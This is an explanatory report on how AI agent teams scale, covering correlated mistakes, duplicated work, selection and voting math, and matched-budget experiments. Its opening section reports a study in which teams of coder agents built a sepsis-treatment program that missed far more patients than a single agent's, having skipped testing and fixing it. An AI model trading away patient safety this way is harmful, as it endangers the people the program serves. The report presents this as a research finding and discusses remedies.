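Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people, such as witnesses to an emergency who all fail to call for help. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams with a shared goal. They were following up a finding by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. A project manager agent divided each programming job among eight coder agents, all running the same model as the single agent they were compared with.

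In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experimenters wanted to see whether a team would give up more safety than a single agent.

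A more capable model does not reliably make a more responsible team. With Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12–17 for the other models.

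Agents in teams were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank by 84%. This fits diffusion of responsibility well, though the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news job.

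In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder was responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Having the agents review each other's work was not enough, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. The coders had the same weights as a single agent that would have checked the whole program, but each was assigned only part of it.

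## How often do copies repeat each other's work and mistakes?

Copies can also duplicate each other's work and leave other jobs undone. Two copies with the same instructions tend to try the same ideas and make the same mistakes because they lack the differences in training and habits that two people bring to a problem. At first, the copies differ only because a model picks each token partly at random.

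How much this repetition harms a team's results depends on what the team needs from its members. It may need only one of them to succeed, it may keep the best of many results, or it may pool many judgments into one. In all three cases, adding members brings diminishing returns even when coordination takes no effort.

### Trying until one copy succeeds

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

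1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* = 0.01, ten attempts give a 10% chance of success, 100 give 63% and 300 give 95%. The first attempt raises the chance by one percentage point, but the hundredth raises it by 0.37 points because an earlier attempt has often succeeded by then. If *p* = 0, the problem will remain unsolved however many attempts are made.

A real list of problems usually contains a mixture. Suppose a copy succeeds half the time on 40 problems out of 100, 1% of the time on another 30, and never on the rest:

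| Attempts per problem | Solved out of 40 (*p* = 0.5) | Solved out of 30 (*p* = 0.01) | Solved out of 30 (*p* = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| 100 | 40 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The last 9,000 attempts at each problem achieve nothing.

However, *p* describes a copy working alone, and information from another copy can raise it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models win these games easily. In one game, none of 64 agents working alone cleared every level, but teams of five that shared their findings did so in 65% of trials. The solo success rate *p* may have been above zero, but even at 4.5%, where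 all 64 agents would fail only 5% of the time, at least one of five independent agents would succeed in just 21% of trials.

Across all 25 games, teams of five won as often as 33 independent agents, but all their wins came from four games. The teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as five agents working separately. On a set of command-line tasks where agents could not reliably measure their progress, two communicating agents did no better than two independent attempts.

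### Keeping the best of many results

Many tasks have no single right answer, so a team can let every copy produce a result and keep the best one. If quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected quality of the best of *n* independent results is

μ + *a*(*n*) × σ,

where *a*(*n*) depends only on the number of results. It is 1.5 for 10 results, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Going from 10 results to 100 gains one standard deviation, but a team that already has 10,000 results needs about a million to gain another.

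In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the gains from adding agents shrink. They ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 tasks, such as writing formal proofs or speeding up code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score automatically. On every task, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 achieved. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored well but varied little from run to run, so running it again added little.

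Agents did better in small teams than the same number did working alone. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a lone agent scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten that shared a forum averaged 79.0, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 lone agents and 92 from ten teams of ten, a 13% advantage for the teams. The measured advantage was 17%.

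Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran a single team of 100, the ten smaller teams beat it by 8% to 30%. A single team produces only one result, so there are no others to choose from, and the large team's members tended to copy each other until they had all settled on one solution. The evidence on large teams is limited, though, because each team size was run only one to five times.

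### Why picking the best needs a reliable checker

None of these gains are available unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded or which result is best. Suppose a checker gives each result a score that has correlation *r* with its true quality, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing the result with the highest score then gives an expected quality of

μ + *r* × *a*(*n*) × σ.

If *r* = 0.5, choosing from 10,000 results gains 1.9 standard deviations, which a perfect checker could gain from about 23 results. If *r* = 0, choosing is no better than picking at random.

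The same problem arises when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all the right ones but also 2% of the wrong ones. On average, it accepts one right answer and about two wrong ones from 100 attempts, and 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones from 10,000. Extra attempts make it almost certain that something will pass, but an accepted answer still has only about a one in three chance of being right.

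Software can check a program's speed or a formal proof almost perfectly, but judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing is much harder. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the ratings did better, roughly matching the consistency of human peer reviewers.

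### Pooling judgments

A team without a checker can average its members' estimates or let them vote. Suppose each of *n* estimates has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows that *n* correlated estimates are worth only

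*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones:

| Copies | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

This is Amdahl's formula with the correlation ρ in place of the serial fraction, so it has the same kind of upper limit, 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, any number of copies is equivalent to at most five independent judges.

Voting has a similar limit. Suppose a misleading yes-or-no question causes each copy to answer wrongly 60% of the time. A single copy has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of 101 copies has only about a 2% chance. If each copy is instead right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of random errors, but it also makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong.

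Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. In results from 71 models, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In results from 349 models, on questions that mostly had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

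These rates are not values of ρ, and some of the agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer. But the rates mostly describe models from different companies, and copies of a single model should agree even more. When two closely related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so improving the models may not stop them from repeating each other's mistakes.

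Shared mistakes also make models worse checkers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family.

### How much does variety help?

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared teams of identical agents with more varied ones on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Adding identical agents stopped helping at about four. The table shows how many agents of each kind it took to match a team of 16 identical ones, and the best accuracy that voting teams reached at any size:

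| Team | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating | Best accuracy when voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different prompts | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different prompts and models | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

The different prompts told agents to act as, for example, an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The second row is the most relevant to a workforce of copies, which can have different prompts but not different weights. Different prompts reduced the number of agents needed but hardly raised the best accuracy the team could reach.

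Yang and colleagues explain the results by counting "effective channels", meaning lines of reasoning that don't repeat one another. In their model, if each channel has a probability α of supplying any missing piece of evidence, *K* channels leave (1 − α)^*K* of the uncertainty unresolved. This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, except that *K* counts different lines of reasoning rather than agents, so sixteen agents that reason alike have a *K* of about one.

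These experiments used small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the numbers may differ for current models. The figures for single-model teams are averages over three models, so a mixed team's advantage over copies of the best model may be smaller.

### Two agents, two features, four implementations

Copies that think alike waste effort as well as votes. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from CORAL, a research system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language. Two started from the same version of the program, and both decided to make it reject a certain kind of duplicate name. The second agent submitted a nearly identical change two minutes after the first and got the same score.

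Both agents noticed the overlap but then picked the same next feature. The second agent posted a note claiming it so that teammates would work on something else, but the first agent had last checked the notes before that and built the feature too. Within 13 minutes, the pair had implemented two features twice, and neither repeat improved the team's best score. CORAL still recorded both repeats as improvements because it compared each one with the version its agent had started from.

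Some duplication would happen even if agents had no habits in common. If ten agents each pick one of ten tasks at random, they cover 6.5 tasks on average. If every agent favours the same task and picks it 70% of the time, they cover only 3.6.

Zhang and colleagues saw workers favour the same idea in their own system, where an adviser agent normally gives each worker a different experiment. In a test, they withheld these assignments from three workers that could not see each other's work. In each of the three runs, all the workers chose the same feature as each other. In one run, the adviser had proposed three different tasks, but all three workers added the same feature for decoding text, and none of them improved the score. Agents that built a C compiler also kept fixing the same bug. Economists include a term for duplicated effort in models of research growth.

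### Searches that get stuck

Agents can also repeat themselves by making smaller and smaller variations on what they have already tried. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that shared its results and periodically started afresh. All three had the same total budget. The table shows the average final result over three runs:

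| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Processor code, cycles needed (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Four separate agents beat one agent on three of the four tasks, but soon levelled off on two of them. In the second half of the budget, they improved by only 1.2% on the programming contest and 2.4% on the processor code. They kept improving on the grid puzzle.

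The agents became more cautious as their sessions grew longer. On the contest task, before a team first started afresh, the median change it made to its program shrank from about 150 lines to 30. On the processor code, single agents produced nothing new in 532 of 763 turns, nearly always because they said they could make no further progress. One said at 1,710 cycles that it had reached the practical limit, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team with forgetting reached 1,077.

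Agents in a team forget by discarding their conversations, notes and all earlier versions except the best one, then continuing from that version with empty contexts. The teams in the table did this three times, but they also shared their results, so the table doesn't show how much of their advantage came from forgetting. Tan and colleagues tested this by continuing contest runs that had levelled off, each both with and without forgetting. The team improved by another 1.4% without forgetting and by 9.2% with it, and forgetting brought the cost down to little more than half. The gain varied a lot between the three repetitions, but forgetting also helped single agents and separate agents.

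Papailiopoulos (2026) tested a milder version of this remedy in *Fork-and-Flush*. Independent runs of one agent often got stuck at very different scores, each trying solutions from a narrow range that the paper calls an idea basin. Chance can therefore lead copies to different ideas, but each copy then has trouble leaving its own. The method periodically splits a run into several, each with all the existing files but an empty conversation, and continues from the best one. Over 13 tasks, it scored 44.4% higher than picking the best of several independent runs with the same computing power.

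It is less clear whether agents should also discard their notes. In another CORAL run described by Zhang and colleagues, a useful feature was lost when a program without it became the team's best. An agent found the feature in a note more than two hours old and restored it, setting a new best score. A team that had discarded its notes would have lost this idea. But two other agents then restored the same feature without improving the score further.

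### Getting copies to try different things

The most direct way to reduce duplicated work is to assign copies different directions. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the adviser's assignments, progress over the next 100 million tokens fell by 10% to 84% in four comparisons. The adviser used less than 0.6% of the tokens.

An orchestrator can also make things worse. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator in some of their teams of ten. These teams did worse than both teams with a forum and independent agents on all three tasks reported. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of each other's findings only through it. This result is not directly comparable with that of Zhang and colleagues, whose workers could not see each other's results with or without assignments. An orchestrator seems to help agents that would otherwise not know each other's plans, but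 it may not be worth the delay if they can already see what their teammates are doing.

Agents can also divide up the directions themselves if the software enforces their claims. Park and colleagues required each agent to reserve a numbered slot and declare an approach that differed from those already declared. The file system prevented two agents from taking the same slot, so a claim did not depend on anyone rereading the notes. An agent could switch to a teammate's approach only after seeing that it was clearly better, and even then had to keep one difference.

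In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) had teams of agents work on 11 problems, such as packing circles and finding short routes. After agents read each other's complete solutions, their next proposals became more alike within a single round. This hurt teams that combined Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models, which had started with different solutions. It slightly helped most teams that used only one model, probably because their solutions were already similar.

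A team can get both variety and teamwork by exploring separately before it works together. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) draw on research on human organisations to organise AI agents. Their mathematics system works in phases, which include exploring alternatives to its first line of reasoning and having a team check each promising answer. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a set drawn from research mathematics. Independent agents solved 35%, an ordinary team of four solved 57%, and the phased system solved 78%. The phased system solved only about five more problems than the ordinary team, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

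In another test by Lattimer and colleagues, ten agents worked either as one group or as several separate teams. Which arrangement worked better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

### When repetition is useful

Repeating work is useful when the purpose is to catch mistakes. Suppose one copy misses 30% of the faults in a program. Three copies that missed faults independently would together miss only 2.7%. But if a third of the first copy's misses are faults the model can never detect, and the rest are random slips, three copies miss 11% of the faults and any number of copies misses at least 10%. A second or third check is therefore well worth doing, but after that a different kind of check is more useful than another copy.

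Running the code is one such check, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), AI agents from 35 laboratories shared papers, data and code for twelve weeks. The agents produced few new ideas but checked work reliably when they ran the code. Before publishing their studies, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had claimed. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files so that others could check them.

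Criticism without such a test works best when the fault is easy to find. In one problem that Ann and colleagues used, the total weight of some items had to stay below a limit. Teams of three different models debated it and produced a valid solution in all ten runs, while teams built from one model did so in two out of ten. In another problem, a set of numbers could not contain any three that were evenly spaced, so a critic had to search many combinations to find a violation. The mixed teams never produced a valid solution to this problem, while teams built from one model did so in six out of ten runs.

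Replication works better when it produces new evidence. If a second copy repeats an experiment with fresh samples, its random measurement errors are independent of the first copy's, even though both copies have the same weights. If it only reanalyses the same data, it may make the same wrong assumption and confirm the first copy's mistake.

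## What happens to performance when agents are added under controlled conditions?

Adding agents to a team increases coordination overhead and repeated work, but it also gives the team more tokens to use. More tokens often improve results even when a single agent uses all of them. Experiments can separate these effects, but their results depend on what is held equal between the team and the single agent.

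### How the comparison decides the answer

Suppose that one agent with a budget of *B* tokens scores *s*₁(*B*) on a test, and a team of *n* agents with *nB* tokens in total scores *s*ₙ(*nB*). The team's advantage has two parts:

*s*ₙ(*nB*) − *s*₁(*B*) = [*s*₁(*nB*) − *s*₁(*B*)] + [*s*ₙ(*nB*) − *s*₁(*nB*)].

The first bracket is what one agent would gain from the extra tokens, and the second is what the team adds beyond that. An experiment with an unlimited budget measures their sum, while a matched-budget comparison measures only the second. The split varies a lot between tasks. For Avalon-M1, extra tokens alone account for about three quarters of the team's gain on professional work, but only a sixth of its gain on hard-to-find facts.

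A third option is to give the team and the single agent the same amount of time. Ten agents that all work for an hour can use ten times as many tokens as one, so this comparison favours the team. It suits a company with a deadline and spare chips. A company whose chips are all busy should compare them with equal token budgets, because giving one agent more tokens leaves fewer for the others.

When a team and a single agent get the same total token budget, the team has less left for the work if every member has to read the same material. If a task comes with 20,000 tokens of instructions and the total budget is 100,000, one agent has 80,000 tokens left after reading them. Four agents have 20,000 left between them, and five have none. If each of the five needs to read only its own fifth of the instructions, they have 80,000 tokens left between them, the same as one agent.

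The choice of single-agent baseline matters as much as the budget. A weak baseline is an agent that stops as soon as it has an answer. Stronger ones think for longer, make several attempts and pick the best, or use software designed for working alone. Zarov and colleagues tested a model called Inkling Small on difficult software repairs. It solved 47.1% of them alone in OpenCode, a standard coding tool, and 21.6% as a team in the software built for Avalon-M1. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar software, so they also ran the model alone in the team software. The team still scored lower than this baseline on 12 of 16 tests.

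Experimenters also have to separate the effects of teamwork from the limits of their equipment. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Five ways to organise the same budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) reports the broadest matched-budget experiment. This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied correlated errors. The experiment covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a test and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and every configuration had the same instructions, tools and token budget.

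Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google's research blog, describe the five arrangements:

| Arrangement | How the agents work |
|---|---|
| Single | One agent does every step and remembers all of it |
| Independent | Agents work on parts of the task without communicating, and the software combines their results at the end |
| Centralised | An orchestrator delegates the parts and combines the results |
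| Decentralised | Agents message one another directly until they agree |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator delegates, but the workers can also message one another |

Earlier researchers had reported that adding agents reliably improves results, as in the well-known paper *More Agents Is All You Need*. Kim and colleagues argue that much of this evidence came from tests that a model can answer in one go, such as short programming exercises. Several agents can vote on such an answer, and their random mistakes tend to cancel out. In longer tasks, each agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, so an early mistake affects everything after it. The agents also come to have different information. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' views of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions.

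They therefore chose four tests that require many steps: financial analysis, web research, planning in a game, and office tasks such as those a worker does with several programs. The results differed enormously:

- On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.9% higher than a single agent.
- On web research, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher and centralised teams 0.2% higher.
- On game planning, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

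These are relative changes, so an 80% improvement could mean a rise from 30% of questions correct to 54%, or from 5% to 9%.

The financial questions suited a team because separate agents could study a company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on what earlier steps have used up or made possible, which explains why a team gained nothing. Under Amdahl's law, though, extra workers on a sequential task don't make performance worse. The team did much worse than a single agent because the token budget was fixed. The agents had to divide it and use part of it for messages, which left each one too little for the planning. A team with tokens to spare could have let one agent do all the planning while the others waited.

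The preprint also reported that adding agents hurts performance more as the number of tools rises. A coding agent may have 16 or more tools for searching, editing and testing, and an agent with a small share of the token budget has few tokens left to use them well.

Kim and Liu define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Compared with a single agent, it was 17.2 times as high in independent teams and 4.4 times as high in centralised ones, whose orchestrator could catch some mistakes before combining the results. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong final answers, because if a single agent fails 40% of its tasks, a team that fails all of them has only 2.5 times as many failures. The comparison between the two kinds of team is more useful than either number, and it supports checking agents' work before combining it.

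### The threshold of single-agent skill

Kim and colleagues found that one agent's performance alone was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks in a test, adding agents tended to lower the score.

A simple model shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a single agent succeeds on a share *s* of tasks. A team rescues a share *f* of the tasks that the single agent would have failed, but spoils a share *b* of those it would have completed. The change in the score is then

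*f*(1 − *s*) − *bs*,

which is zero when *s* = *f*/(*f* + *b*). If *f* = 0.18 and *b* = 0.22, the threshold is 45%. A team gains 10 points when the single agent scores 20%, and loses 14 points when the single agent scores 80%, because there are few failures left to rescue and many successes to spoil.

In this model the threshold depends on how well the team works. If a better orchestrator reduced *b* to 0.06, the threshold would rise to 75%. A larger budget could raise it too, since agents with enough tokens should spoil fewer tasks. So there is no reason to expect 45% to hold for every model, budget and kind of team.

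In the final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues extended the experiment to 260 configurations and six tests. They also checked the threshold on two tests of practical computer work, SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of these new configurations.

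How impressive the threshold's accuracy is depends on how often teams helped. If they had failed to help in 90% of the new cases, always predicting failure would have been right 90% of the time without the threshold. The same caution applies to the finding that the statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing. Random guessing among the five arrangements would be right 20% of the time, but always picking the most common winner would do better.

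### What the final version weakened

The preprint presented its findings as quantitative scaling principles for agents in general. The final version calls the threshold a "practical selection rule" and says it is not a universal principle.

The statistical model also explains less than it first seemed to. In the preprint, it accounted for 51% of the variation in scores on configurations it had not been fitted to. With more tests, the figure fell to 37%, or 41% with a measure of the AI models' ability that was closer to the tasks, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

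The model's range has also narrowed. The preprint said the model could make predictions for kinds of task it had not been fitted to, and reported that it explained 89% of the variation when one of the four tests was left out of the fitting. The final version recommends it for choosing an arrangement within a familiar kind of task. This makes the model much less useful to a developer with a new type of project, who first has to run a single agent on some examples to see how well it does.

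The preprint named three dominant effects: the extra overhead of coordinating agents that use many tools, the threshold, and error amplification. The final version's abstract omits the first but keeps the threshold, along with error amplification in proportion to the single agent's score. Kim and colleagues report that the error effect remains significant under a stricter statistical test (*p* = 0.030). This test is necessary because results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations from six benchmarks contain much less information than 260 unrelated experiments.

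The broader message also changed. In January 2026, Kim and Liu concluded that smarter models would increase the need for teams if developers chose the right arrangement. According to the final version's title, capable models can outgrow the benefits of working together.

Zarov and colleagues' results for Avalon-M1, a model trained for teamwork, allow a rough check of whether teams start to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scores above 45%. The single agent scored above 45% on eight tests and below it on the other eight. A team with a budget of eight specialists gained an average of 1.8 points on the higher-scoring tests and 5.4 on the lower-scoring ones, so teams helped more where the single agent was weaker. But the team beat the single agent on six of the eight tests in each group, with no sign that gains turned to losses at 45%. The teams also used more tokens than the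 single agent, which Kim and colleagues' matched-budget rule would not have allowed.

### Vals AI: two current models building web applications

*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model evaluation company Vals AI, tested the team features that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications. In a team, a lead agent could delegate to as many as five subagents at once. Other agents then clicked through each finished application, and its score was the share of their checks it passed.

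Each model worked at two levels of effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons. Vals AI did not limit the teams to the single agent's budget. The table gives the average score, the average cost per application and the median running time, in each case for one agent and then for the team:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost | Minutes | 95% interval for the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
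| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12.4 → 11.9 | +2.3 to +12.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38.4 → 27.6 | −1.7 to +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20.3 → 26.6 | −3.2 to +2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 74.7 → 174.1 | −1.4 to +8.3 |

Using a team multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 5.1. Only Sol's gain at medium effort was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). If teams made no difference, four comparisons would produce at least one result this strong only about 2% of the time, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke. The other three intervals include zero but do not rule out a useful effect. The interval for Opus at maximum effort runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

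Sol's team may not have been the best use of the money, because a single agent working at higher effort might have scored as well for the same price. Raising the single agent's effort from medium to maximum cost $3.60 more and added 11.4 points. If the score rose in a straight line with cost, a single agent at the team's price of $3.07 would score about 83.5%, 1.4 points below the team. If extra effort brought diminishing returns, as it usually does, the single agent would score above that line and might match the team. These are estimates, because Vals AI did not test an effort level between medium and maximum.

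A single agent running a better model also outscored a team for less money. One Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while the Sol team at maximum effort scored 90.4% for more than twice as much.

Most of the extra cost came from rereading, even though the model's provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Every subagent had to reprocess the specification and its own earlier work at each step. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents reread a median of 224 million tokens per application and the lead agent another 17 million, compared with 55 million for a single agent. An experiment that gave both setups the same number of output tokens would leave out this cost.

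The two models organised their teams differently, although both leads had the same short instructions. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. At maximum effort this gave a speedup of 1.4. Opus's lead usually began by writing an agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the previous one, so the team took longer than one agent at both levels of effort, and 2.3 times as long at maximum effort. Such an agreement might have prevented the rounding failure in the invoice programs, but here it lengthened the critical path without clearly improving quality.

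### Teams of up to 100 on day-long tasks

The controlled tests so far involve small teams. Anthropic tested much larger ones for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the report on abilities and risks that it published with the model in September 2026. According to Zarov and colleagues, teams of 1 to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. They describe these as the largest fixed teams anyone has reported.

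Scores that still rise at 100 agents are consistent with the usual advice. The documentation for Anthropic's own Claude Code warns of diminishing returns beyond a handful of agents, but returns can diminish while scores keep rising. The documentation also addresses people who pay for every token, while a test of what a model can do may ignore the cost. If all 100 agents work for the full 24 hours, they can use 100 times as many tokens as one agent. Zarov and colleagues do not give the scores or say whether the teams shared a fixed budget, so we can't tell from their description how much of the improvement came from teamwork.

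The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the agents helped one another either. Scores would also rise with diminishing returns if 100 agents worked without communicating and someone kept the best of their results. To show that the agents helped one another, researchers would need to find that a team of 100 outperforms the best result a good selector picks from 100 agents working separately.

Long tasks favour large teams in one respect. If hiring, planning and reading the instructions take half an hour, that is half of a one-hour task but only 2% of a 24-hour one. Avalon-M1's smaller teams showed this pattern, falling behind the single agent at first and overtaking it later. Most of the tests by Vals AI ended within 40 minutes, which left a team little time to make up for the time it took to get organised.

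### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model | Team | What was held equal | Result of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, preprint | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Four kinds of team | Instructions, tools and tokens | 81% better on finance, 39–70% worse on planning |
| Kim and colleagues, final version | Three model families | Four kinds of team | Instructions, tools and computing budget | Rarely helps when one agent already does well |
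| Vals AI | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | A lead and up to five subagents at once | Task and grading, but not cost or time | One significant gain in four, at 1.8–5.1 times the cost |
| Zarov and colleagues | Avalon-M1 | A chief executive and up to eight specialists | Output tokens | Similar average score in a third of the time |
| Opus 5.5 system card, as Zarov and colleagues describe it | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 to 100 agents | 24-hour tasks | Scores rise with diminishing returns |
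| Mieczkowski and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 to 5 agents | Task, but not tokens | Median speedup of 1.36 with assigned tasks, 0.88 without |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference in budgets. Sol's team gained 7.3 points even though the single agent already scored 77.6%, far above the 45% threshold. But the team cost 2.5 times as much as the single agent, while the threshold comes from teams that had to share one agent's budget. The two results are compatible if extra tokens account for most of Sol's gain. The pattern across the Vals AI tests also fits the general idea of a threshold, since the only clear gain came where the single agent scored lowest.

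The task matters even when the budget is the same. In one experiment, the same kinds of team did well on finance and badly on planning, a gap that differences in accounting cannot explain. Similarly, Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI's documentation recommends subagents to customers for work that divides into concrete, independent parts and warns against them when agents must keep changing the same material.

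Some studies also use the same word for different arrangements. In the preprint by Kim and colleagues, each "independent" agent did part of a task and software combined the parts unchecked, so one bad part could ruin the whole. In the comparison by Zarov and colleagues, each separate agent attempted the whole task, so a bad attempt did no harm as long as the selector rejected it. This is why separate agents look dangerous in one study and nearly as good as a team in the other.

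A test can measure only how well a particular model uses a particular kind of team. Opus and Sol had the same instructions and the same limit of five subagents, yet one team was slower than a single agent and the other was faster. Avalon-M1 benefited from the same team software that lowered the scores of two models not trained to use it. Results from older models, or from models not trained for teamwork, may therefore understate what later models can do, but a team of trained models still needs to be compared with a single agent given equal resources.

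## What have the largest agent teams built, and what do they show about scaling?

The largest agent teams have worked on real projects for companies that wanted a proof or a working program and had no need to find out what half as many agents would have achieved. These projects are therefore weak evidence about the value of each added copy. They are better evidence about how to organize a large team so that its agents keep doing useful work, because several developers have described what they tried before they found an arrangement that worked.

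### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began on September 1, 2026, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI tried its new internal model on all the open ones and some other problems, including easier ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their own group.

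The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two state that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and two that it can break down, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups, so work did not have to wait for someone to judge which answer to pursue, but some groups used their tokens searching for proofs they never found.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler proof to read.

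OpenAI encouraged the groups to explore different approaches. Later, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this guidance.

About 88 hours after the first agent started, the agents had proved that the motion can break down. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

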